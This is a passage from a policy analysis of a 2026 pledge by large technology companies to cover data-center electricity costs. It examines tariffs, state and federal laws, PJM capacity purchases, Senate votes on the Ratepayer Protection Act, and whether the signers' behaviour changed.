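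Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, though people often cite its figure as if half of all data centers were about to disappear. Latitude Media concluded from the count that delays were the norm. SemiAnalysis objects that most of the projects were at too early a stage for anyone to expect them in 2026. It expects them in 2028 or later, though it considers most of the requests waiting for a grid connection highly speculative.

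Data centers that are never built can raise bills. Suppose the forecast for the invented region is 5,000 megawatts of new demand but only 1,400 arrives. The original customers still pay the extra $7.3 billion for that year, because the auction has already set the price. Real forecasts leave out many speculative requests, so their errors should be smaller than Wood Mackenzie's figure implies, but they can still be large. After utilities in PJM lowered their forecasts, Jefferies analysts said a special capacity purchase planned for 6,800 megawatts could shrink to as little as 630 (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

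Utilities are asking for larger upfront payments and more collateral to discourage speculative requests. This should work better on small developers than on hyperscalers. A company that plans to spend $5 billion on a data center may be willing to risk a $20 million deposit at each of three sites to find out which can connect it first. It could then build one data center and pay all of that data center's costs, after leading utilities to plan for three.

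## What could make the promises binding

A deposit or exit fee protects other customers only if a utility has the right to collect it, and the pledge gives nobody that right. Utilities, states and federal regulators have other ways to make a data center pay, and most of these apply to every large customer, including companies that did not sign the pledge. The table matches the pledge's promises with the instruments that could enforce them.

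| Promise in the pledge | What could enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bring or buy new power supply | A condition for connecting, or a charge for plants that someone else pays to have built | PJM's planned purchase of new capacity |
| Pay for delivery upgrades | Federal rules for shared transmission, state rates for retail customers | FERC's June 2026 orders |
| Pay for unused power | A large-load tariff | Virginia and Ohio |
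| Help in power shortages | A law that lets the grid operator call on large customers | Texas's 2025 law |
| Invest in local jobs | Conditions on a tax break | Virginia's sales tax exemption |
| Protect consumers from price increases | A federal ban on connecting data centers to the grid | The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, not passed |

The jobs promise is the easiest to replace with a binding requirement. Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax on their equipment, generally if the company creates at least 50 jobs. A company that falls short can lose the exemption.

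### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff comes closest to an enforceable version of the pledge. Once a state commission approves the tariff, the utility has to charge its rates and the customer has to pay them. If the customer stops paying, the utility can keep the customer's collateral, cut off power or sue. The tariff binds whoever holds the account with the utility, so a developer that rents its building to a technology company owes the minimum payments even if neither company signed the pledge.

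From January 2027, Virginia's tariff requires Dominion Energy's large customers to pay for at least 85% of the line capacity and 60% of the generation they contract for. The minimums affect only customers whose demand stays below those levels. A data center that contracts for 300 megawatts but peaks at 200 pays for 255 megawatts of lines and 200 of generation. If it peaks at 100, it pays for 255 megawatts of lines and 180 of generation. The lower minimum for generation is defensible, because Dominion can use a spare power plant to serve other customers but has little use for a substation built for a data center that doesn't need it.

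Ohio's utilities commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full demand. Companies must also show they can afford the commitment and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

Ohio's 85% is the same as Virginia's, but it protects other customers less. Ohio has restructured its electricity industry, so AEP Ohio owns power lines but no power plants, and its tariff can recover only the cost of the lines. A data center there buys its electricity from a competing supplier. If the data center's demand raises the price in PJM's capacity auction, other customers pay the higher price too, whatever the tariff requires.

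The tariff may still help them indirectly. AEP Ohio's forecast of data center demand fell by more than half after companies had to commit money, and removing speculative projects from forecasts can lower PJM's auction price for the whole region.

Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 of the new tariffs. The thresholds differ, which gives developers an incentive to stay just below them. For instance, a company could try to divide a 60-megawatt campus into three 20-megawatt accounts. A well-written tariff applies its threshold to the total demand at a site.

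Tariffs can also change in the next rate case. A utility that wants to attract data centers can ask its commission for easier terms, and the commission can grant them. A signed 14-year contract is harder to undo, but it protects customers only from the costs of the data center it covers.

### State laws

A legislature can prevent its utility commission from relaxing the rules. Oregon did this in 2025 with a law that puts data centers above 20 megawatts in a separate rate class and requires them to sign contracts of at least 10 years.

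Florida followed in 2026. The state House voted 92–16 to pass SB 484, which requires large customers to pay their full cost of service, according to Particle.news' *Florida House Backs Amended Data-Center Bill With Ratepayer Protections*. Utilities had to file compliant tariffs by October 1. Governor DeSantis signed the state's data center law in May. Some lawmakers were worried that the House had removed the Senate's provisions on disclosure and nondisclosure agreements. The requirement to pay doesn't depend on disclosure, but residents will find it harder to check whether a company is meeting it if they can't see what the company agreed to.

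Texas has the closest legal equivalent to the pledge's backup power promise. Its 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more. In an emergency, the grid operator can direct those with backup generators to run them or cut their power use, and utilities must be able to disconnect large customers that connect after 2025. The grid operator therefore decides when a company must help, a question the pledge leaves open.

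The same law requires a developer to disclose whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state that could lead it to drop the project. The developer must also pay at least $100,000 for the utility's study of its connection. That fee is trivial for a company planning a $5 billion data center, so the disclosure is probably more useful, although it doesn't cover duplicate requests in other states, such as Oklahoma or Louisiana.

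Other states have been more cautious. California legislators considered requiring a special tariff for data centers in 2025 but settled for a law under which the state commission studies whether other customers are paying data centers' costs. Georgia legislators did not pass a bill to stop utilities from charging households and small businesses for serving data centers. The state's protections therefore still depend on commission orders and Georgia Power's agreements. The Democratic majority elected in November can seek stricter terms for future contracts.

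Pennsylvania has relied on voluntary standards for companies and utilities. Its utility commission proposed a model tariff for large customers in late 2025 as a guide for utilities. Governor Josh Shapiro then offered faster permits and other state help to developers that bring or pay for their own power. Like the pledge, Shapiro's offer is voluntary, but the state can withhold its help from companies that don't qualify.

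### FERC and the shared grid

State commissions have little control over interstate transmission rates, so the pledge's promise on network upgrades depends partly on FERC. In an October 2025 directive, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider rules for connecting customers above 20 megawatts to the transmission grid. He proposed that these customers pay for 100% of the network upgrades assigned to them, which is clearer than the pledge's "adequate" share, though the directive didn't mention ratepayers.

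Wright had asked for final action by the end of April 2026. In June, FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to revise their rules for connecting data centers or justify them. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* judged that this would probably be much faster than issuing a national rule. The order also avoided a dispute over jurisdiction. States regard connecting retail customers, including data centers, as their business, while FERC regulates the transmission lines that the data centers connect to.

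Under the Federal Power Act, FERC can issue orders replacing transmission rates or rules that it finds unjust or unreasonable. Once it accepts a grid operator's new rules, utilities and their customers have to follow them, and a company can't avoid an upgrade charge by leaving the pledge.

However, the orders don't cover utilities such as Georgia Power that are in regions without a grid operator. A federal charge to a utility also may not be passed on to the data center. If a grid operator bills a utility $200 million for an upgrade that a data center made necessary, the state commission still decides whether the data center or all customers repay it. Making the data center pay therefore takes both FERC's rule and a state tariff.

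### Buying new plants for PJM

PJM's planned purchase of new capacity is the main attempt to enforce the supply commitment. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the 13 governors in PJM's territory urged PJM in a statement of principles to hold a special auction offering 15-year contracts to new power plants. Data centers that had neither brought their own supply nor agreed to use less power during a shortage would pay the cost. The administration and governors also wanted to extend the cap on capacity prices. The White House expected the auction to support more than $15 billion of construction.

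PJM did not sign the statement and is not bound by it. PJM has to write the rules and get FERC's approval. But the design would avoid the pledge's uncertainty about what counts as new power, because PJM would buy only new capacity and charge those who had brought none.

PJM revised its plan in 2026 to reduce the risks to utilities. Jefferies analysts estimate that lower demand forecasts could shrink the purchase to less than a tenth of its planned size. The smaller purchase would be welcome if the demand dropped from the forecasts was speculative, but a problem if the data centers arrive anyway, because PJM is already short of capacity.

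PJM also charges utilities and other electricity suppliers for capacity, rather than charging retail customers directly. If a utility receives a $50 million bill for new plants, it needs a tariff that passes that cost to data centers. Otherwise the cost could end up in the rates of the households the program is meant to protect.

In July, the PJM board proposed that large customers without their own capacity be the first to lose power in a shortage. The proposal would encourage companies to bring supply but not require it. A company with enough generators might reasonably accept the risk of being cut off.

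### The text of the Ratepayer Protection Act

The *Ratepayer Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would write part of the pledge into law. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the bill on June 18. A House committee revised it in July and approved it 52–0 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026).

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), sets a standard for electricity rates. A data center's rate must be designed to recover "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it, even if the data center ends its contract or stops buying power. Before building the upgrade, the utility must also obtain financial assurances or contributions that cover its cost.

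The bill's standard is stronger than the pledge in places. If a company cancels, the pledge may not cover a half-finished line, but under the standard the utility would already hold security for it. The standard would also go further than Virginia's tariff, which guarantees only 60% of a company's generation charges during its contract and lets a company that leaves stop paying when the contract ends.

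The standard covers a data center with peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at a single site or campus, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a campus into small accounts. But it applies only to customers that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law, and existing contracts would continue unchanged.

The bill's first version covered any large customer. According to Argus Media, manufacturers objected because it could include energy-intensive factories, while the Data Center Coalition endorsed it. The committee then narrowed the bill to data centers. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* noted that this could anger technology companies, which want the same treatment as other large power users. They have a fair point about costs, since a 100-megawatt steel mill may need the same substation as a 100-megawatt data center. The better reason to single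 out data centers is risk, because their developers are asking for far more power than they are likely to use.

Charging the incremental cost protects other customers best when the grid is short of capacity. In the expensive case of the first section's hypothetical utility, the bill's standard would recover all $300 million the data center added, instead of the $217 million a uniform rate would collect. In the cheap case, a rate that only met the bill's minimum would collect $100 million instead of the uniform rate's $183 million, and other customers would lose the saving. Florida's "full cost of service" seems better suited to the cheap case because it can include a share of the existing grid's cost.

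The bill also does little about capacity auctions. In New Jersey, utilities don't build power plants, so they have no generation upgrades to charge for. If a company's new data center raises PJM's capacity price, the company could satisfy the standard in full while households pay the higher price.

### Why states could say no

Congress would have added this standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). PURPA lists federal standards for electric utilities but doesn't require states to adopt them. A state commission has to consider each standard, hold a public hearing, and decide in writing whether it is appropriate. Congress used the same method in 2021 for standards on electric vehicle charging and demand response.

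The bill's deadlines, one year to start considering the standard and two years to decide, would also have applied to city-owned utilities and cooperatives that set their own rates. If the Senate had passed the bill on September 30 and Trump had signed it at once, the last decisions could have come in the fall of 2028.

PURPA lets an electricity customer take part in the proceeding and go to state court if the commission ignores its duty to consider a standard. A consumer group in a state with no large-load tariff could therefore force a public discussion of one, but it couldn't force the commission to adopt one.

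Many states wouldn't have needed to hold a new proceeding. The July text exempts a state if it has already adopted a comparable standard for the utility, its commission has held a proceeding to consider one, or its legislature has voted on one. Virginia and Ohio would probably qualify because of their tariffs, but a state that had considered a comparable rule and rejected it would apparently qualify too. The bill would have had the most effect in states that had not yet considered such a standard.

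This indirect approach has a constitutional reason. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld PURPA's requirement that states consider federal standards, but only by 5–4. It later held that Congress can't order states to enact or administer a federal program, so Congress probably could not have made the bill binding simply by replacing "consider" with "adopt."

Congress could still pass a binding law. It can regulate companies and utilities directly, and the majority in the 1982 case thought Congress could have taken over the utility regulation that PURPA left to the states. It could also give FERC more power. Either choice would take authority from state commissions, which many members of both parties are reluctant to do.

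### Two failed attempts in the Senate

The day after the House's 417–3 vote on September 16, Jon Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the energy committee, objected. He then asked for consent to pass his own bill, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected.

Heinrich objected that telling states to consider a rule wasn't enough, and said Congress needed to pass "real legislation, with real teeth." He also wanted developers to consult communities, conserve water, and use clean energy and batteries, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Husted argued that doing nothing would be worse for both the industry and households. If people believe every new data center raises their bills, he said, communities will reject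 projects, construction will slow "and China will gain ground."

Roll Call reported that four Democrats voted to take up the bill on September 30: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. The vote was 57–43, which would have been enough to pass the bill by a simple majority but fell short of the 60 votes needed to take it up.

Majority Whip John Barrasso said Democrats had voted against a principle that had "overwhelming bipartisan support." Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, agreed that data centers should pay for the grid upgrades they need but said the bill "does nothing to establish this requirement," according to Boudreaux (2026), in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*. Durbin was right about the bill's text, but Barrasso could reply that a weak bill was better than none, as almost every House Democrat had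 evidently thought two weeks earlier.

The election affected both sides' calculations. Husted was trailing Sherrod Brown when the Senate voted. Chuck Schumer, quoted in KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*, accused Republicans of trying to score political points by bringing up a bill they knew would fail. But Republicans needed only three more votes, and Democrats could have denied them a campaign issue by supplying those votes.

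### Stronger bills

Several members of Congress have proposed duties that states couldn't decline. The table shows how they differ from the House bill.

| Bill | Customers covered | What they would pay for or do | Who would impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centers of 100 MW or more | All generation and grid upgrades needed to serve them | States, if they choose |
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | Large customers of 150 MW or more | Certain transmission upgrades | FERC |
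| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act (Schiff) | Large customers above 50 MW | All grid upgrades, plus new generation and flexible demand | Federal law |
| GRID Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | New data centers, and existing ones after 10 years | Use power sources separate from the grid | Federal law |
| Power for the People Act (Van Hollen and Tonko) | Data centers | Local transmission upgrades | FERC, grid operators and states |

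Heinrich introduced the GRID Savings Act on August 3 (National Association of Counties, *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*, 2026). He said the bill "gives teeth" to the companies' promises (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay*). The bill would require companies to pay for the equipment that connects them to the grid. Those that also fund larger transmission upgrades would receive reliable service in exchange.

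Heinrich's bill is more binding than the House version but covers fewer costs. Suppose serving a 200-megawatt data center requires $300 million of transmission and a $500 million power plant. If the state adopted the House standard, the company would owe the full $800 million. Under Heinrich's bill, it could owe at most $300 million, but the state couldn't excuse the company from paying. Latitude Media warned that the bill would reopen the jurisdictional questions that FERC's June orders had avoided. Siegel (2026) reported in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that Heinrich plans to push the bill if Democrats take control of the Senate.

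Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to a mandatory version of the pledge. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Senate bill would make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (2026), a customer above 50 megawatts would have to do three things before connecting: pay for its grid upgrades, arrange new generation and be able to reduce its demand. The pledge lets a data center open before its power plant does, and requiring these steps first could prevent that.

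The GRID Act would go much further than making companies pay. It would require new data centers to have power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones 10 years to find them, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, from Senator Hawley's office. The bill would also guarantee that data centers don't raise consumers' utility prices and make operators disclose how much power they use and expect to use.

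In Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026), Ari Peskoe described the Senate bill as a ban on new grid-connected data centers. He thought it would be easy to implement and would stop utilities from shifting costs, since they couldn't connect these customers. Craig Lawrence, a partner at the investment firm Energy Transition Ventures, doubted that Congress had the constitutional power to pass it and predicted that courts would strike it down. The Supreme Court's 1982 decision gives some reason to doubt that prediction, because it treated electricity as a clear case of interstate commerce.

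A larger weakness of the policy itself is that moving existing data centers off the grid would remove customers who help pay for power plants and lines already built. The remaining customers would have to cover those costs, so the bill could cause the cost shifting it is meant to prevent. Data centers with their own gas plants would also still compete with utilities for turbines and fuel.

The Power for the People Act would leave data centers on the grid but let grid operators delay or refuse a connection that threatened reliability or affordability, according to *Section by Section for Power for the People Act*, from Representative Tonko's office. This is one of the few proposals that could address higher market prices, because a grid operator could keep out new demand until supply caught up. FERC would have to make data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they require. But the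 bill relies on the same PURPA procedure as the House bill to set separate rates for data centers, so states could again decline to adopt them.

### The permitting bill after the elections

Congress returned to the subject within days of the November elections, with a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. The Senate voted 73–25 on November 9 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, although House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries opposed it as written (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Advances Permitting Reform Bill In 73 To 25 Vote*). The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House approved the Senate's version 249–176 on December 1 and sent it to Trump (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). Trump had urged Congress to pass it.

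The bill would make sure data centers pay for the energy they use, according to the Associated Press report *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (ABC News, 2026). Schumer and 14 other Democrats voted for it, while Hawley and one other Republican voted against it.

A duty to pay for energy doesn't by itself settle who pays for a shared transmission line or a higher capacity price. Its value to households will depend on which costs regulators include and how far federal authority extends into state rates. FERC's authority was already contentious in the Senate. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Permitting bill advances in Senate* that the sponsors amended the permitting bill to address concerns about it, but that Democrats in both chambers still wanted changes.

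The permitting provisions could affect electricity bills as much as the payment rule. Faster approvals for power plants and transmission lines could shorten the wait for new supply, although they won't make more turbines or transformers available.

Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project said the bill would lead to more gas plants for data centers and weaken public health protections. Other critics said it would make it harder for communities to challenge energy projects. A law that makes companies pay could therefore also make it harder for people to stop a gas plant beside a data center. Oregon's Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, tried to add amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands, but the Senate passed the bill without any amendments from rank-and-file members.

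## Whether the pledge changed what the companies do

There is little evidence so far that the pledge, which nobody can enforce, has changed what the companies do. Most of the seven had promised to pay their own electricity costs, or had agreed to similar contract terms, before March 4. Since then, trade groups that represent several of them have opposed California bills that would make such promises binding. Many of the companies' contracts are confidential, so the pledge may have had effects that outsiders can't see.

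### Promises made before the signing

Microsoft published the most complete earlier version of the pledge on January 13, seven weeks before the signing. *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists five commitments to the communities where Microsoft builds, owns and operates data centers. The first is to "pay our way" so that the data centers don't raise local electricity prices. Others concern water, taxes and jobs.

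Microsoft promised to ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it. It would contract for electricity in advance and pay for the transmission and substation improvements its growth required, which it called one of its "existing practices." It had also contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation on the Midwest grid, more than double its consumption at the time. The plan therefore covered most of what Microsoft agreed to in March, except explicit promises to pay for unused power and provide backup generation.

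Sierra Club's *Just Vaporware* (2026) reports that a Wisconsin utility expected new data centers for Microsoft and Oracle to cost its other customers $1.5 billion if it didn't change its practices. Microsoft said in January that it supported a new rate structure in the state that would charge "Very Large Customers" for the electricity required to serve them. Households will benefit if that structure prevents such a cost shift, but Microsoft backed it before signing the pledge.

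The White House may still deserve some credit for Microsoft's plan. Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers* quotes Trump's demand that big technology companies "pay their own way." *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz 2026) reports that the White House was discussing a pledge with large technology companies by mid-February. Companies that expected to sign something had a reason to announce their own terms first. The pressure that led to the pledge could therefore have changed their behavior even if signing it added nothing.

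Technology companies were also under pressure from Democratic senators. In December 2025, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal sent them questions about their effect on electricity bills. KEYT, a California television station, reported that seven companies replied, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

In its January reply, Google (2026) said it paid for all the electricity its data centers used and for new infrastructure "directly attributable" to their growth. It had designed a standard contract, the Capacity Commitment Framework, under which a large customer makes a binding commitment before the utility builds anything. Several utilities had adopted it by November 2025. Google also said it could move computing work to other times or places when the grid was short of power, which resembles the pledge's commitment on reliability.

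In its letter to the senators, Amazon said it had accepted terms to protect other customers, including minimum charges, financial guarantees and contracts of at least 10 years. In Indiana, regulators had approved an agreement between Amazon and the utility NIPSCO that the company expected to save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years, including credits of roughly $7 a month for households. In July, the White House cited savings of at least $1.4 billion from NIPSCO's parent company, NiSource, in support of the pledge. Most of those savings were apparently already in place when Amazon wrote its letter.

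Rich Powell, chief executive of the Clean Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy clean power, made the broader claim that the seven companies had been contributing to the cost of the grid "for years." He wrote this after the signing, according to Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge*. He noted that corporate buyers had contracted for more than 127 gigawatts of clean energy since 2014, of which at least 65.6 gigawatts was operating.

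These figures show that large companies were paying for new supply long before the pledge. They are weaker evidence that households were protected. The total includes buyers other than the seven signers, and some of the signers' own projects are abroad, where they do nothing for U.S. households. Amazon told the senators that its portfolio of more than 34 gigawatts covered 28 countries.

Powell's claim is also awkward for supporters of the pledge. If the companies were already doing what they promised in March, those practices did not prevent the jump in PJM's capacity prices, and continuing them is unlikely to prevent the next one.

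### Anthropic's separate commitment

Anthropic is not on the White House list of signers, but on February 11 it made a commitment that is stricter than the pledge in some ways. In *Covering electricity price increases*, it promised to pay for the grid equipment its data centers need and for the data centers' effect on market prices.

The table compares the three sets of terms.

| Subject | Pledge (March) | Microsoft (January) | Anthropic (February) |
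|---|---|---|---|
| New supply | Build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" power | Contract in advance and help utilities add supply | Work to bring new power online to match its needs |
| Grid upgrades | "All new" delivery upgrades, with "adequate" network costs | Transmission and substation improvements its growth requires | 100% of the upgrades needed to connect |
| Higher market prices | General promise against "price hikes" | General promise not to raise prices | Estimate and cover them until new supply is online |
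| Unused power | Pay for it | No explicit promise | No explicit promise |
| Power shortages | Backup generation "whenever possible" | No explicit promise | Systems to cut its use at peak demand |
| Rented data centers | Not addressed | Not covered | "Exploring" further steps |

The most important difference is Anthropic's promise on market prices. Suppose its data centers raised the capacity price by $2 per megawatt-day in a region that buys 100,000 megawatts for other customers. Those customers would pay an extra $73 million a year. The pledge's five specific commitments would not clearly require a company to repay that money. Anthropic has promised to cover it, with utilities and outside experts helping to estimate the amount.

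Anthropic's announcement has no formula for that estimate, so its promise is as hard to measure as the pledge's. Customers would also need some way to receive the money, such as a credit on their bills, which a utility would have to arrange.

Anthropic's terms protect other customers less than the pledge does if a data center closes. Anthropic plans to pay for grid upgrades through higher monthly electricity charges. Suppose a $120 million upgrade adds $1 million a month to its bill for 10 years, but the data center closes after four. Anthropic would have paid $48 million, and other customers could owe the remaining $72 million unless the contract has an exit fee. The pledge's promise to pay for unused power is meant to prevent this.

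Microsoft's January plan covers only data centers the company builds, owns and operates, so it leaves out rented ones, as Anthropic's commitment does.

Two companies that didn't join the pledge until July had also made promises by March. Equinix, a developer that rents out data center space, told the senators in January that it had signed take-or-pay agreements for two large US campuses. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, said it gave utilities long-term commitments so that they could plan without speculative risk.

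### The seven companies since March

The companies' statements at the signing suggest that the pledge continued what they were already doing more than it changed it. Google's Ruth Porat said the pledge affirmed a "long-held commitment," according to the White House. Engadget's *Big tech companies agree to not ruin your electric bill* reported that Amazon, Google and Meta issued press releases promoting their existing policies.

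The table shows examples of what each company had promised or done before March 4 and what it has said or done since. It is not a complete record of their contracts.

| Company | Before March 4 | At the signing or later |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Contracts of 10 years or more with minimum charges | Called the pledge a "baseline"; lobbied on data center bills in California |
| Google | Standard contract for large customers; flexible computing | Reaffirmed its existing commitment |
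| Meta | Support for nearly 28 gigawatts of clean energy | Said the pledge gave it certainty to keep building |
| Microsoft | Five-point community plan | Extended the plan to Canada and repeated its US terms |
| OpenAI | Promise to pay its own way | Signed a contract in Georgia that allows cuts in its power |
| Oracle | Work with utilities to fund grid upgrades | Promised to pay its own way and hire locally |
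| xAI | Large battery installation near Memphis | Promised 1.2 gigawatts of power and more batteries |

Microsoft would probably have kept the same policy without signing the pledge. In January, before the pledge, it promised to pay US rates high enough to cover its electricity costs and said that plans for other countries would follow. In April, it made the same promise in Canada, where the pledge doesn't apply. Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) committed the company to "full cost recovery" so that its data centers would not raise Canadians' electricity prices. Its US terms also changed little, and a May handout, Microsoft's *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), repeats the January promise on rates.

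OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power is harder to judge. The state commission approved it after OpenAI signed the pledge, and its provision for cuts at peak demand fits the pledge well. But OpenAI had already promised to pay its own way, as Latitude Media noted in March. Georgia Power had also made promises to its other customers in December 2025, so it had good reason to seek strict terms from OpenAI even without the pledge.

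Of the companies' commitments, xAI's is the most likely to be new. Gwynne Shotwell presented the company's plans as "additional steps" taken as part of the pledge. Besides developing its own main power source, xAI would expand its batteries until they could provide enough backup power for the city of Memphis. This battery promise is more specific than the backup promise in the text that all seven companies signed. But Shotwell gave no completion date in the published statement, and xAI needs a lot of power for its supercomputers regardless of the pledge. Evidence that xAI had planned a smaller project before March would strengthen the case that the pledge changed its plans.

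The main dispute over Meta concerns the deal for its planned data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which supporters count as a success. In January, before the pledge was signed, Earthjustice asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to investigate the project's financial structure. Earthjustice was acting for the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which feared that the project could raise costs for Entergy's customers. The pledge doesn't settle the dispute, because the effect on customers depends on the terms of Meta's financing and its contract with Entergy.

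In July, less than five months after the pledge, the Sierra Club said there had been "minimal tangible progress" in protecting ratepayers, in a statement carried by CleanTechnica's *Utilities & Big Tech Pay Lip Service, “Pledge” to Keep Costs Down* (2026). By then, the companies had had enough time to publish which contracts they intended to change.

### Opposition to California's bills

California is a better test of whether the companies want to be held to their word. Matthew Freedman told Boak and Daly that signers were resisting efforts to do so, but he is a party to the dispute. His group, the Utility Reform Network, cosponsored two of the bills, SB 886 and SB 887, according to Agri-Pulse's *California lawmakers consider strict controls on data centers*.

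California's SB 886 would require the state utility commission to set separate rates for data centers that prevent cost shifting. Its author, Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, said it would put into law promises that Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic had made at the White House (California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy, *California Technology Innovation and Ratepayer Protection Act*, staff analysis, June 2026). Anthropic had not signed the pledge, however. The registered opponents included the Data Center Coalition, the trade group TechNet and the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, which signed the pledge a month later. None of the seven original signers registered as an opponent.

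The companies' lobbying on data centers was mostly indirect. *The Data Center Backlash Is Here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026), an article for the news outlet CalMatters, found no filings showing that Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI had lobbied lawmakers directly on data centers in the first half of the year. But Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Data Center Coalition, which opposed nearly every bill to regulate the industry. Amazon lobbied directly, spending more than $500,000 on 33 bills, including several on data centers. It did not respond to CalMatters' request for comment.

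The evidence for Freedman's charge is therefore strong against the trade groups and weaker against individual companies. A company doesn't control every position its trade group takes, though it can disagree publicly. Microsoft's situation is particularly awkward because it promised in its January plan to advocate for new electricity rates for large users.

Anthropic also paid a lobbyist to work on data center issues in California. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the company neither supported nor opposed any specific bill.

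Industry groups argued that the bills would make California companies less competitive, delay construction and burden data centers more than other kinds of projects. The last complaint has some basis in the changes to SB 886. In March, the bill covered all new customers that connected at transmission voltage and used at least 75 megawatts, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *California Technology Innovation and Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). By May, Padilla had limited it to data centers and lowered the main threshold to 25 megawatts.

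The May version also went beyond the pledge. It would have required data centers to fund enough new zero-carbon power to meet at least half of their needs in each hour, and to pay a share of the state's costs for wildfires and environmental programs. A company could intend to pay for the equipment it needs and still oppose those requirements.

That defense weakened in June, when committee staff recommended removing the zero-carbon requirement and shortening the minimum contract from 15 years to 10. Amazon had told the senators in January that it accepted contracts of 10 years or more elsewhere. The industry could have supported a narrower bill that covered only the pledge's promises. The Data Center Coalition did endorse the first federal Ratepayer Protection Act, but that was a smaller concession because the bill left the decision to the states.

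Some objections had little to do with who pays for electricity. Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback* quotes Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, who said one bill's standards were "not attainable" and so it would not speed up approvals.

The industry had fought similar legislation before the pledge existed. Freedman called the cost study that California settled for in 2025 "toothless," according to LAist. In 2026, the Data Center Coalition, one of the companies' trade groups, had two of its three most expensive quarters of lobbying in California, which suggests that signing the pledge did not change how the companies approached binding rules.

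California legislators had done more than the industry. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), they announced a compromise on two data center electricity bills on August 28, with Governor Gavin Newsom's participation, and both houses passed the bills three days later. KTVU's *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills* lists SB 886 among the measures passed that night.

### Records that could show a change

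The pledge gave seven companies one set of promises in place of their differing policies, and it added an explicit promise to pay for unused power, which Microsoft's January plan had lacked. It also gave utilities and developers a text to sign in July. A contract's date alone is not enough to show whether the pledge changed its terms, because a contract signed in June 2026 probably resulted from talks that started before March.

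To tell whether the pledge had an effect, an outsider would have to compare signers with companies that hadn't signed. Suppose a signer's new contracts made it pay for at least 70% of its reserved power in 2025 and 85% in 2027. If the minimum for other companies rose from 65% to 80% over the same period, both groups increased by 15 percentage points, and new state tariffs would be a likelier explanation than the pledge. The July expansion made this comparison harder because so many developers joined. Anthropic remains outside, but one company is too small a comparison group to establish what the signers would have done without the pledge.

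The comparison would need several kinds of records:

- For each contract, the date talks began, the minimum payment, the length, the collateral and the exit fee.
- For each grid upgrade, the total cost and how much of it the company paid.
- For each new power plant, the date its owner decided to build it, the date it opened and the data center it serves.
- For each power shortage, how much the company cut its use or how much backup power it supplied.

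Some of this information is in public rate cases, but much of it is not. Google told the senators that the terms of its electricity contracts, especially prices, were "for the most part confidential," although regulators could review them. It added that the confidentiality clauses allow disclosures required by law. A state could therefore require companies to release the terms.

There appears to be no complete public tracker of whether the signers are keeping their promises. Sierra Club's *Artificial Integrity Report* is meant to become one, with case studies from several states. In July 2026 it still had placeholders for a map and company rankings, but it already had the headings "Failing Consumers" and "Failing Communities." Choosing the verdict before adding the data will make it hard for the report to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

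The companies could publish much of the evidence themselves. Microsoft promised in January to release water-use figures for each of its US data center regions, along with its progress in replacing that water. It made no similar promise about what it pays for power lines and substations.

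## Which power plants will supply the data centers

The pledge names no energy source, so companies can keep their supply promise with gas, solar, nuclear or even coal power. In practice, speed matters most. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's survey of data centers that plan their own power plants, estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 500-megawatt data center three years late would lose its owner at least $15 billion in revenue, so the owner will usually accept an expensive or inefficient plant that starts sooner.

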